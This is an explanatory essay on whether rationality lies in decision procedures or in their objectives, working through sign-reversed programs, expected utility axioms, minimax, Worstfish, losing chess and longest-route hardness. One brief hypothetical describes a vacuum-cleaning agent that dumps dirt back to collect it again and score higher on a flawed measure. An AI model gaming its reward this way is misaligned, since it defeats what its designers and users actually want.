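# Whether rationality belongs to decision procedures or to the objectives they optimise

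## Procedures, objectives and the main definitions of rationality

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use "rationality" to mean, roughly, the quality of reasoning or choosing well, but they disagree about what has this quality. Economists mostly apply the word to choices and take the chooser's aims as given. Psychologists tend to apply it to the thinking behind a choice. Some philosophers also apply it to aims, so that a person could reason faultlessly towards an aim that no rational person would have. The difference hardly matters for everyday purposes, because good thinking and sensible aims usually occur together. It matters much more for a simple computer program, where adding a minus sign can reverse the objective while leaving the decision procedure the same.

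A program receives a list of options, each with a number attached, and returns the option with the highest number. Given three investments with yearly profits of 10, 40 and 70, it returns the third. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of each number, the program compares −10, −40 and −70 and returns the first, which is the worst investment. Nothing else has changed, and both versions read the same data, make the same number of comparisons and finish in the same time. It is not obvious whether the altered version is less rational or just as rational with a different aim.

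A *decision procedure* is a rule or algorithm that takes a description of a situation, and usually an objective, and returns a choice. The *objective* is the quantity the procedure makes as large or as small as possible. A *maximiser* picks an option with the highest value of the objective, and a *minimiser* picks one with the lowest.

### Whose payoff it is

The altered program looks foolish because most readers assume that the profits belong to its user. If the numbers were yearly costs instead, the program that picks 10 would be the sensible one and the original would waste money, though the code of both would be unchanged.

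It helps to distinguish payoffs, utility functions and performance measures. A *payoff* is a number attached to an outcome, such as dollars or points, and need not measure what the chooser wants. A *utility function*, by definition, represents an agent's own preferences, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. A *performance measure* is a standard of success set by an outside judge, and it may differ from the agent's utility function. Suppose an adviser prepares a company's tax return, and the payoff is the tax due. The client's utility falls as the tax rises, the treasury has an interest in collecting more, and the adviser's firm may judge her on how many returns she files in a week. If she makes the tax as small as the law allows, she serves the client well and the treasury badly. To judge whether she is rational, we therefore need to know whose objective she is pursuing as well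 as that she is minimising the tax.

An agent that minimises payoffs may well be maximising utility. Whether it could minimise its own utility depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On his definition an agent prefers whatever it picks, so nobody can minimise their own utility. An observer who seemed to find such a person would have written the utility function with the wrong sign. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson, and the more common view today is that a preference is a mental ranking. If that is right, a person can rank one option above another and still take the lower one, through carelessness or weakness of will. Someone who did this at every choice would be minimising their own utility, and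 most people would call that irrational.

Similar mismatches turn up in judgements about AI systems. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys how the field uses the term "rationality" and finds no unified definition of a rational agent. It also notes that language models can appear irrational because people evaluate them by metrics that differ from the goals of their training. Such a model may not be failing at what its training optimised. This distinction helps locate the fault, but a system that is rational only by its training objective is of little use to someone who needs correct answers.

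### Minimising f is maximising −f

Write f(x) for the number attached to option x. An option x\* minimises f exactly when f(x\*) ≤ f(x) for every available x. Multiplying both sides of an inequality by −1 turns it round, so the condition is the same as −f(x\*) ≥ −f(x) for every x. But that is just what it means for x\* to maximise −f. In symbols:

argmin f = argmax (−f), and min f = −max (−f).

For the three investments, the smallest of 10, 40 and 70 is 10. The largest of −10, −40 and −70 is −10, and changing its sign also gives 10.

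Minimising a quantity is equivalent to maximising its negative, so the word "minimise" gives little reason to doubt that a choice is rational. A standard example of rational choice, used by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that keeps proteins, vitamins, minerals and calories within set bounds, given the prices and contents of the available foods. An engineer whose software can only maximise could enter the costs with a minus sign and get the same diet.

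The identity does not cover the effort needed to solve a problem. An algorithm may exploit a feature of f that −f may lack, such as having no negative values. Minimising f and maximising f are also different problems, and one can be much harder than the other, even though minimising f has the same solutions as maximising −f, and maximising f the same solutions as minimising −f.

### The axioms of expected utility, reversed one by one

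The investment example has no uncertainty in it. Where outcomes are uncertain, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is expected utility theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The theory deals with lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

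EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

On this theory, a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy for such a ranking. The axioms concern which lotteries the agent *weakly prefers*, meaning likes at least as much as another. If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function for which the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

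A reversed agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when the original agent weakly prefers B to A. Does the reversed agent still satisfy the axioms?

**Completeness** requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the original agent meets this requirement, so does the reversed agent, because it reverses each strict preference and keeps each indifference.

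**Transitivity** means that if an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C. Suppose the reversed agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C. Then the original agent weakly prefers C to B and B to A, so by transitivity it weakly prefers C to A. The reversed agent therefore weakly prefers A to C.

**Continuity** requires that if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it is indifferent between B for certain and some mixture of A and C, say a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The reversed agent ranks C above B and B above A, so it also needs a mixture of A and C that it considers exactly as good as B. The same mixture works, because reversing an agent's preferences leaves its ties unchanged.

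**Independence** requires an agent to rank lotteries A and B the same way after each is mixed with a third lottery C in the same proportion, for any mixture that isn't entirely C. For example, suppose one coin toss gives A on heads and C on tails, and another gives B on heads and C on tails. If the original agent prefers B to A, it must prefer the second toss to the first. The reversed agent then prefers A to B and the first toss to the second, so it also satisfies the axiom.

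The reversed agent therefore meets the same standard of rationality as the original. Its utility function is −u, because changing the sign of every number in an average changes the sign of the average. The same holds in Leonard Savage's version of the theory (1954), in which the agent's own degrees of belief replace stated odds. Reversal changes the sign of the utilities and leaves the beliefs unchanged.

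Intransitive preferences also remain intransitive when reversed. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with the same stamp and 30 cents less. If her ranking of the stamps is reversed, but she still prefers more money to less, the dealer can do the same by offering the swaps in the opposite order. The argument chiefly assumes that stamps and money combine freely and that each swap is always worth some payment to her, but these assumptions don't depend on the direction of the cycle.

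Not everyone accepts the axioms. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases. In a classic example, each of 1,000 cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Completeness is also disputed, since a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. These disputes do not affect the symmetry between an agent and its opposite, because preferences that satisfy any one of the axioms still satisfy it when reversed. Dropping an axiom therefore drops it for both agents, and the coffee example applies equally to a drinker who prefers the sweetest cup.

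The symmetry depends on averaging, however, and some rivals to expected utility theory do not simply average. One very cautious rule judges each option by its worst possible outcome. If one option gives a utility of 6 for certain and another gives 0 or 10 on a coin toss, the rule picks the sure 6, because 6 beats 0. When the signs of the utilities are changed, it picks the sure option again, because −6 beats −10. Reversing the choice would also require changing the rule to judge each option by its best outcome, which replaces caution with recklessness. Anyone who thinks that rationality demands this kind of caution therefore cannot treat an agent and its mirror image as equally rational, as expected utility theory does.

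### What scaling and shifting leave alone

The four axioms fix the utility function only up to a *positive affine transformation*. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant gives a new function that describes the same preferences. Similarly, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies each reading by 9/5 and adds 32, but does not change which days are warmer than others.

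Take the same two options, 6 for certain against a coin toss between 0 and 10, and let an expected-utility agent choose. Under three versions of the utility function the comparison comes out like this:

| Utility function | Sure outcome | Coin toss (average) | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 6 | 5 | the sure outcome |
| 2u + 3 | 15 | 13 | the sure outcome |
| −u | −6 | −5 | the coin toss |

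The utility functions u and 2u + 3 describe the same agent. The function −u describes an agent that reverses all of the first agent's preferences and is indifferent between the same options. No positive scaling and shift can turn u into −u unless the agent is indifferent between all options.

This result makes it hard to use the theory of choice to show that the altered program is irrational. The axioms treat both signs alike, even though the sign is one of the most important facts about an agent's preferences.

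### Definitions that attach rationality to different things

*Instrumental rationality*, which some authors call means-rationality, is choosing suitable means to one's ends. It is a relation between a choice and an end, so the same act can be rational given one end and irrational given another. Buying the investment that returns 10 is instrumentally irrational for someone who wants to be rich, but rational for someone who wants the smallest possible profit this year, perhaps for tax reasons.

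*Rationality of ends*, or ends-rationality, is having ends that reasons support. By this standard, a person who seeks financial ruin for its own sake may be irrational even if she pursues it skilfully. Many philosophers think that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons, which allows this kind of criticism. Others, following David Hume, doubt that an end can be contrary to reason.

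Simon distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. Behaviour is *substantively rational* when it is appropriate to achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints. Once the actor's goals are fixed, the environment alone determines which behaviour is rational in this sense. In the diet problem, where a shopper seeks the cheapest foods that meet a set of nutritional requirements, there is only one substantively rational answer, and it does not matter how the shopper arrives at it. Behaviour is *procedurally rational* when it results from appropriate deliberation, so it is judged by how the actor reached the decision.

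The two can differ because finding the best answer may be impractical. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest tour of many cities could in principle list every tour and pick the shortest, but the number of tours grows so fast with the number of cities that no computer could finish the list for a large problem. Advising him to take the shortest tour is therefore useless, even though one exists. A theory of procedural rationality instead offers him an efficient way to find a good tour. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a related idea, *bounded optimality*. A program is boundedly optimal if it does best on a given machine in a given class of environments.

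Simon also described an experiment that bears on the minus sign, though he did not use it for that purpose. Subjects watch a random sequence in which one symbol appears 70% of the time and another 30%, and they earn a reward for each correct prediction of the next symbol. The best policy is to predict the common symbol every time, which is right 70% of the time. Subjects almost never do this, because they look for a pattern and end up guessing each symbol about as often as it appears. That makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the experimenter rewarded wrong predictions instead, the best policy would be to predict the rare symbol every time, which is wrong 70% of the time. Always predicting the common symbol would be the worst policy, wrong only 30% of the time, and the pattern-seekers would be wrong 42% of the time. Someone who always names the common symbol when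 wrong answers are rewarded has at most a sign error, since reversing the sign would make the policy optimal. The pattern-seekers' guessing looks much more like a defect of procedure, because it falls short of the best policy under either reward and no change of sign would repair it.

In *Rationality*, John Broome treats rationality as primarily a property of people. He considers acts and beliefs rational or irrational only derivatively, through the rationality of the person who does or holds them. To be rational, on his account, is to have an internally coherent mind, which means meeting a number of requirements. One is not to have contradictory beliefs. Another, the instrumental requirement, is roughly that if you intend an end, and believe both that some means is needed for it and that the means will not come about unless you intend it, then you intend the means. You violate this requirement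 if you intend to visit Venice, believe that you must buy a ticket to get there and that you will not buy one unless you intend to, but do not intend to buy one. Another requirement, which Broome calls enkrasia, is to intend to do what you believe you ought to do.

Because these requirements concern only the mind, Broome rejects the view that rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one actually has. In his example, a hotel guest can escape a fire only by jumping from the window, but she doesn't know there is a fire. Her reasons require her to jump, but it would be odd to call her rational if she intended to. In his *Précis* (2015) of the book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome adds that he believes rationality gives people reasons to meet its requirements, but that he cannot demonstrate this.

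Reversing a person's aims mostly preserves coherence in Broome's sense. A person who intends to stay away from Venice, and so doesn't buy a ticket, is as coherent as the traveller who buys one. But reversal can violate enkrasia, the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do. If a person's aims reverse overnight while her beliefs about what she ought to do stay the same, she now intends the opposite of what she thinks she ought to do. She has become irrational without any fault in her choice of means. A preference ordering over lotteries can't represent this conflict because it contains no beliefs about what one ought to do. Broome's standard can therefore classify as irrational some reversed agents that satisfy the four axioms, but only agents that hold such beliefs.

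The definition most familiar in artificial intelligence comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines a rational agent as one that, for each possible sequence of observations, selects an action expected to maximise its performance measure, given those observations and its built-in knowledge. Because the definition concerns expected performance, a pedestrian who checks that a street is empty, steps out and is hit by a cargo door falling from a passing airliner is unlucky, not irrational.

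Their main illustration is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, the machine is rational, because no other agent can expect to score higher. If it also loses a point for each movement, the same machine is irrational, because it keeps moving after both squares are clean. If dirty squares earn the points instead, and movement is not penalised, no agent can expect to score lower than the same machine, because by the max–min identity whatever scores highest on a measure scores lowest on its negative.

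Russell and Norvig keep the performance measure outside the agent because an agent that graded itself could achieve perfect rationality by persuading itself that everything had gone well. They make a similar point about a learning chess program, which may observe that it has checkmated its opponent but needs an external standard to classify this as a good outcome. An agent may also have its own utility function, a kind of internal copy of the performance measure. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility is rational by the external measure. If a programmer puts a minus sign in the internal copy alone, the agent will maximise its utility without error and do as badly as possible by the external measure.

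Outside judges can choose the wrong measure too. If a designer rewards the vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it collects, it may dump the dirt back on the floor to collect it again. This behaviour is rational by the definition, and the fault lies in the designer's measure.

The table below compares the definitions. The last column supposes that the sign of the objective changes.

| Definition | What it is a property of | Does the change of sign alter the verdict? |
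|---|---|---|
| Instrumental rationality | The pair of act and end | Yes if the act stays the same, no if the choice reverses too |
| Rationality of ends | The objective | It can, since reasons may support an end and not its opposite |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | The objective, as a whole ordering of lotteries | No |
| Broome's coherence | A person's mind, and acts only through it | Not if all the person's attitudes reverse together |
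| Simon's substantive rationality | The pair of act and given goal | Yes if the act stays the same, no if the choice reverses too |
| Simon's procedural rationality | The procedure | No, unless the new problem calls for a different method |
| Russell and Norvig's rational agent | The pair of agent and outside measure | Yes, unless the agent and the measure both reverse |

### Three answers to the puzzle

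One answer is that rationality belongs to the procedure. The two investment programs are then equally rational, because they do the same work equally well and differ only in their objectives. The symmetry of the axioms supports this answer, as does the ease of the repair, since one keystroke turns the worst chooser into the best. But the owner of the altered program loses money on every decision, and it is strange to praise a procedure that never achieves its purpose. The answer also assumes that a procedure and an objective can vary independently. A bold version of that assumption is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

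On another view, rationality belongs to the objective. The altered program is less rational because there is no good reason to seek the lowest profit. This matches how many people react to the example, but the view needs an account of which ends there is good reason to pursue, and the axioms don't provide one. It also needs to explain why the same code stops being irrational when the numbers turn out to be costs rather than profits.

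The remaining answer is that rationality belongs to the fit between procedure and objective. The altered program is irrational if the minus sign was a mistake, and rational if its user wanted the lowest number. Most of the table supports this answer, and it seems the most natural reading of the tax adviser and the vacuum cleaner examples. However, it is hard to say what the procedure has to fit. If the standard is the agent's own utility function, and observers infer that function from the agent's choices, then every consistent chooser automatically fits its objective and the altered program cannot be irrational. If an outside judge sets the standard, the program can be irrational, but only relative to that judge, whose own aims may be as odd as the program's.

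## A chess program that plays to win and one that plays to lose

The investment program made a single choice and had no opponent. A chess program makes dozens of choices, and an opponent moves between them, so a programmer who wants to reverse its objective must change more than one sign. If the programmer misses one, the program will be bad at both winning and losing.

### Minimax on a small tree

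Suppose Anna and Ben play a game of two moves. Anna goes left or right, then Ben pays her one of two amounts. If she goes left, he can pay $3 or $9. If she goes right, he can pay $5 or $6. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning whatever one player gains, the other loses. A single number therefore describes the result for both, and Anna wants it to be large while Ben wants it to be small.

We can find Anna's best move by working backwards from the end of the game. On the left Ben would pay 3, because 3 is less than 9, and on the right he would pay 5, so Anna should go right. This method, called *minimax*, takes the smallest number wherever Ben chooses and the largest wherever Anna chooses.

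Anna makes sure of at least $5 by going right, and Ben makes sure he never pays more than $5 by always picking the smaller amount, so neither can do better. Game theory counts both as rational, and Ben's aim of minimising the payment seems natural because it is his money.

Chess has the same structure, with 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. But no program can work back from the end of the game. A chess position has about 35 possible moves on average, so there are about 1.5 million possible sequences of two moves by each side. Programs instead look some way ahead, estimate the value of each position where they stop, and run minimax on the estimates.

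They also skip moves that cannot affect the result. Once Anna knows that right is worth 5 and sees that Ben could limit her to 3 on the left, she doesn't need to look at the 9. This shortcut, known as alpha–beta pruning, works equally well for Ben with the comparisons reversed.

### One routine for both players

Programmers often write minimax in a form called *negamax*, which has no minimising step. It always scores a position from the viewpoint of the player about to move. What is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the score v of a position p is

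v(p) = max over moves m of −v(p after m).

In Anna and Ben's game, Anna can end with 3, 9, 5 or 6. When Ben chooses on the left, the routine changes the signs and takes the larger of −3 and −9, which is −3. On the right it takes the larger of −5 and −6, which is −5. For Anna's move it changes the signs again and takes the larger of 3 and 5, which gives the same answer as before, 5.

Minimising a number is the same as maximising its negative, so the programmer can write one routine that chooses moves for both White and Black. It would be strange to call that routine rational only when it plays White, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that a minimiser is less rational than a maximiser.

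### Reversing only part of a program

In a version without an opponent, a program makes two choices in a row. Going left leads to a choice between 0 and 10, and going right leads to a choice between 4 and 5.

A maximiser scores left as 10 and right as 5, because those are the numbers it would go on to take. It goes left and gets 10. A full minimiser scores left as 0 and right as 4, so it also goes left, and gets 0. The two programs make the same first move because the highest and lowest numbers are both on the left.

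Suppose instead that a programmer changes only the last step of the maximiser, so that it works out the scores as before but picks the lowest. It scores left as 10 and right as 5, so it goes right. There it again picks the lowest score, which is 4. A programmer could also make the opposite mistake by having a program work out the scores as a minimiser would and then pick the highest.

| How it scores the options | Which score it picks | Left | Right | First move | Result |
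|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a maximiser | Highest | 10 | 5 | Left | 10 |
| As a minimiser | Lowest | 0 | 4 | Left | 0 |
| As a maximiser | Lowest | 10 | 5 | Right | 4 |
| As a minimiser | Highest | 0 | 4 | Right | 5 |

The program in the third row avoids the left because it plans as if it would pick the 10 there. But once there, it would pick the 0, which is the lowest number anywhere.

This is a fault of procedure under either objective. The program gets 4 when it could have had 0 if the aim is a low number, or 10 if the aim is a high one. Changing the sign of all the payoffs doesn't fix the fault, because that only turns the third program into the fourth, which gets 5. The pattern-seekers in Simon's prediction experiment likewise fell short whichever way the experimenter paid them.

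A preference for the number 4 doesn't explain the program's choices, because changing one payoff changes the number it ends up with. If the 10 becomes a 3, the program scores left as 3 and right as 5, goes left and takes 0. Both 0 and 4 were within reach each time, yet it ended with 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. No fixed ranking of the numbers explains both results, unless the program is indifferent between 0 and 4. Someone could still argue that its preferences depend on the options it passed up, but then almost any blunder would count as a preference.

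So the two-step choice gives some support to the view that rationality belongs to the procedure, because we can find the fault without knowing which objective the program should have. But the fault is a mismatch inside the procedure, between a part that selects for a high number and a part that selects for a low one.

### Engines that choose the worst move

Tom Murphy, a computer scientist, built a chess player much like the third program for Elo World, a tournament he ran in 2019. He wanted a rating scale that reached down to very weak players. Ordinary tournaments can't provide one because their entrants all have some skill and try to win, so a very weak player loses every game. The write-up appeared at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference. In a forum thread titled *Elo World, a framework for benchmarking weak chess engines* (Coulom, 2019), some chess programmers couldn't decide whether it was serious.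 Although the write-up contains jokes, the games and source code are real.

Murphy entered dozens of programs. Some follow a simple rule, such as making a random legal move. Others use Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, at various settings, or mix its moves with random ones to create players of intermediate strength. The player he called Worstfish tries every legal move, uses Stockfish at its lowest difficulty to evaluate each resulting position, and plays the move that Stockfish rates best for the opponent.

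The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about nine games in ten. Murphy started every program at 1,000, used the same number of games for each pair (more than 400), shuffled their order, and took the median of 19 runs.

| Player | How it chooses | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Worstfish | The move Stockfish considers best for the opponent | 189 |
| Pacifist | Avoids giving checkmate, then check, then captures | 287 |
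| Alphabetical | The first move in alphabetical order | 321 |
| Generous | Offers the opponent as much material as possible | 343 |
| Random | Any legal move | 439 |
| Stockfish, lowest difficulty | Tries to win | 1,336 |
| Stockfish, searching a million positions | Tries to win | 2,644 |

Worstfish comes last by nearly 100 points and scores 250 points below random play. It plainly uses Stockfish's chess ability, since a program with no chess knowledge could not pick bad moves so reliably.

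Yet the reversal is only partial. Stockfish evaluates a position on the assumption that both sides will play well from then on. That assumption is fair for an opponent who is trying to win but false for Worstfish, which will keep choosing bad moves. Murphy noticed this problem himself, observing that Worstfish sometimes lets its opponent create a position in which Worstfish has to give checkmate.

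Worstfish won against a program that moves its king as close as it can to the enemy king and otherwise plays at random. On its 37th move, this opponent could have won at once, but it happened to capture a different piece with its queen. Worstfish's only legal reply was to recapture, which gave checkmate. A full minimiser would have looked for such forced wins and avoided them, just as a good player avoids being checkmated.

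A low rating shows that a program rarely beats the others, which can come from skilful losing or from incompetence. The table is therefore hard to read as a ranking of skill at losing, even though Worstfish is at the bottom. The player that chooses moves alphabetically has no aim, yet it rates lower than the one that deliberately offers its pieces. Pacifist, which does no search, rates lower still. Murphy also found that the ratings could swing when he added new players, so small gaps at the bottom deserve little weight.

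### Whether the opponent wants to win

How hard it is to lose depends mostly on the opponent. Anna and Ben's game has four versions, depending on what each is trying to do with the payment.

| Anna wants it | Ben wants it | Anna goes | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Right | $5 |
| Low | Low | Left | $3 |
| High | High | Left | $9 |
| Low | High | Right | $6 |

When only one player's aim reverses, the players no longer compete. If Anna and Ben both want a low payment, they can reach the lowest one available. When both aims reverse, the result is a different zero-sum game, in which the payment is $6 rather than $5 because Ben now rejects the options he used to take.

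This affects what happens when a programmer changes the signs in a negamax program. The routine assumes that the opponent's objective is the opposite of the program's, so changing the sign of every final score reverses both objectives. A program playing Anna's side would then go right, expecting Ben to pay 6. If the real Ben still wants to pay little, he pays 5, and the program misses the 3 it could have got by going left. Unlike Worstfish, the program has a consistent objective throughout, but it has a false belief about Ben.

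A chess player who wants to lose to someone who wants to win is in the situation described in the second row. Losing to a competent opponent takes very little skill. The player can leave the queen where the opponent can take it and stop defending the king, and the opponent will win. A clever player might lose sooner than a careless one, but both will lose.

Losing becomes difficult when the opponent won't cooperate. In Elo World, the least ambitious programs almost never won, even against each other, and most of those games were draws. The chess site Lichess hosts a computer player inspired by Worstfish. This player uses a later version of Stockfish and spends up to a tenth of a second on each legal move. Its profile invites people to try to lose to it. One anonymous game ran to 116 moves and ended in stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check.

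In a selfmate, a type of chess problem, White must likewise force an unwilling Black to give checkmate. Giving away pieces is often a mistake, since White may need them to take away Black's other moves. Losing to an opponent who is trying not to win requires the same kind of planning and calculation that winning usually does.

### Losing chess

In losing chess, also called antichess, the aim is to get rid of all your pieces or to have no legal move. A player who can capture must do so, and the king can be captured like any other piece. Without compulsory captures, both sides could offer pieces and refuse the other's offers for ever. Losing chess therefore changes the rules of chess as well as reversing the objective.

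In *Losing Chess*, Mark Watkins reports a computer proof that White can always win this variant, in which the aim is to lose, by opening with 1. e3, which moves the king's pawn one square. The proof uses minimax with only two values, win or no win. It needs one winning move for White whenever White is to play, but it must cover every reply by Black, starting with the 20 possible replies to 1. e3.

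The proof contains 863,301,867 positions and compresses to 1.3 gigabytes. Watkins's programs ran for the equivalent of 200 to 300 years on a single processor core and searched roughly 10¹⁶ positions to find it. He estimates that this is about 100 times as many positions as other researchers needed to solve checkers, but warns that the comparison may not be very meaningful because perfect play leads to a draw in checkers and a win in this game.

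The search was hard partly because nobody had good instincts about the game. Watkins spent 14 months on the wrong fifth move in one line. When he tried a better one, the proof for that part needed only 2.6 million positions. After he announced the result, several people, including chess grandmasters who had studied the game, told him they had expected 1. e3 only to draw.

Ordinary chess knowledge is a poor guide to losing chess, even when reversed. The two most popular first moves in chess, 1. e4 and 1. d4, both lose at losing chess, as a simple reversal would predict. But 1. f3, among the worst first moves in chess, also loses, as Klaas Steenhuis showed with Watkins's software. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a strong chess program to play losing chess well by picking its worst-rated moves. It would need to search the new game with the new objective throughout.

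The proof has needed one correction. According to the *Losing Chess* project page, Anatoli Shmarlouski found an error in 2019 in the tables of results for positions with few pieces left. The error affected about 40 positions in the proof at the time, and Watkins published a revised version. *Antichess*, a post on Lichess, describes a later computation showing that White wins in fewer than 80 moves even under the rule that 50 moves without a capture or pawn move make a draw.

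The proof is good evidence against the idea that playing to lose is a lower form of play. When both sides want to lose, the game calls for long plans and exact calculation, and experts can misjudge it badly. This doesn't show that losing chess is harder than chess, which remains unsolved. Compulsory captures make losing chess much easier to search. In about 87% of the positions in the proof where it is Black's turn and the game continues, Black has only one legal move.

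Checkers allows a more exact comparison of winning and losing. *Phutball Endgames are Hard* gives a fast way to decide, on a board of any size, whether a player can win immediately by jumping all the opponent's pieces. The method draws the possible jumps as a network of lines and checks whether a single piece could follow every line exactly once, as in the puzzle of drawing a figure without lifting the pen.

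In *Losing at Checkers is Hard*, Bosboom and Congero (2018) studied the corresponding problem for a player who wants to lose, which is to find a move that forces the opponent to win on the next turn. They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The losing problem is harder partly because the player must also consider the opponent's reply, so the two problems are not perfect opposites.

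Bosboom and Congero also studied how cooperation affects the difficulty of a checkers variant in which every move must capture a piece and a player who cannot capture loses. Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. If the two players cooperate, the problem is only NP-complete, because they need to find just one sequence of moves that ends the way they both want, whereas a player facing an opponent needs a reply to every move the opponent might make. As of 2018, nobody knew whether perfect play in ordinary checkers played to lose would end in a draw or a win for one side.

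## Shortest and longest routes on the same map

Losing at checkers is harder than winning partly because the loser must allow for the opponent's reply. But reversing an objective can make a problem harder even without an opponent. A computer can quickly find the shortest route between two towns on a very large map, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds the longest route that visits no town twice.

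People sometimes want long routes. *Max Is More than Min* (Stern, Kiesel and colleagues, 2014) lists uses for them in robot patrols, chip design and searches of peer-to-peer networks.

### Dijkstra's algorithm and its mirror image

A map has four towns, S, A, B and T, and four two-way roads. S–A is 5 km, S–B is 4 km, A–B is 2 km and A–T is 1 km. Only two routes lead from S to T without repeating a town. S–A–T is 6 km and S–B–A–T is 7 km.

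The standard way to find the shortest route is an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It keeps a tentative distance for each town, which is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start. At each step it settles the unsettled town with the smallest tentative distance, meaning it fixes that distance for good. It then checks whether going through that town gives a shorter route to any of its neighbours.

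To look for the longest route instead, a programmer might reverse every comparison. The mirror-image program keeps the longest route so far and always settles the town with the largest tentative distance. On this map the two programs run as follows:

| Step | Dijkstra settles | Tentative distances left | Mirror image settles | Tentative distances left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S at 0 | A 5, B 4 | S at 0 | A 5, B 4 |
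| 2 | B at 4 | A 5 | A at 5 | B 7, T 6 |
| 3 | A at 5 | T 6 | B at 7 | T 6 |
| 4 | T at 6 | none | T at 6 | none |

Both programs return S–A–T, which is 6 km long. This is the shortest route but not the longest. The longest-route program makes its error at step 2, where it fixes the distance to A at 5 km before checking the roads out of B. The route to A through B is longer, at 6 km.

Dijkstra's algorithm can settle towns early because adding a road never makes a route shorter. When it settles A at 5 km, any unchecked route to A would have to pass through an unsettled town at least 5 km away, so it couldn't be shorter. Adding a road does make a route longer, so the version that looks for the longest route has no such guarantee. Stern and colleagues call the property this version lacks monotonicity, which means that no route is better than any route it starts with.

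Letting the program go back and correct A wouldn't be enough. The longest route to B is S–A–B, at 7 km, but it can't be extended to T because the only road to T starts at A, which the route has already used. The longest route to T begins with S–B, which is only 4 km. Shortest routes don't have this problem, since every beginning of a shortest route is itself a shortest route.

A program that looks for the longest route may therefore have to store whole routes, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm needs one distance per town. The number of routes grows very quickly as towns are added. If 20 towns all have direct roads to each other, there are 190 roads, but about 17 quadrillion routes between any two given towns that visit no town twice.

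### Why a minus sign does not help

Another idea is to put a minus sign in front of every length and ask for the shortest route. S–A–T then has length −6 and S–B–A–T has length −7, so the longer route now has the smaller length. But Dijkstra's algorithm relies on no length being negative. And if a route may repeat towns, a driver can go back and forth between A and T forever, taking 2 off the total each time, so there is no shortest route.

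If repeats are forbidden, there is again a shortest route, with length −7. On the original map this rule made no difference, because loops only add distance and so a shortest route never includes one. On the negative map the program has to enforce the rule, which makes the task the same as finding the longest route on the original map.

Other tricks fail too. Subtracting each length from 6 makes long roads short and keeps every length positive, giving lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Dijkstra's algorithm then wrongly picks S–A–T, which totals 6 against 11 for the other route, mainly because it uses fewer roads. Replacing each length with its reciprocal gives totals of 1.2 and 1.75, so the algorithm picks S–A–T again.

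The minus sign does work if the roads are one-way and form no loops. Suppose traffic can only go from S to A, S to B, B to A and A to T. No route can visit a town twice, so the rule against repeats again makes no difference. A program can take the towns in the order S, B, A, T. The longest distance to B is 4, to A it is 6 (the larger of 5 and 4 + 2), and to T it is 6 + 1 = 7. Project planners use this method to work out how soon a project can finish, which depends on the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another.

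So the difficulty depends on the sign of the numbers, together with the rules and the kind of map, and not on maximising as such. If a map listed each road as a loss of 5, 4, 2 or 1, a driver who wanted the highest total would have the easy problem.

### How large the gap is

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

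Finding the longest route without repeated towns is NP-hard. If every road on a map of n towns has length 1, a route that visits every town exactly once has length n − 1, and no route without repeats can be longer. A fast method for finding longest routes could therefore be used to check quickly whether such a route exists, and that problem is itself NP-hard.

A faster computer helps very little with gaps of this kind, which Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

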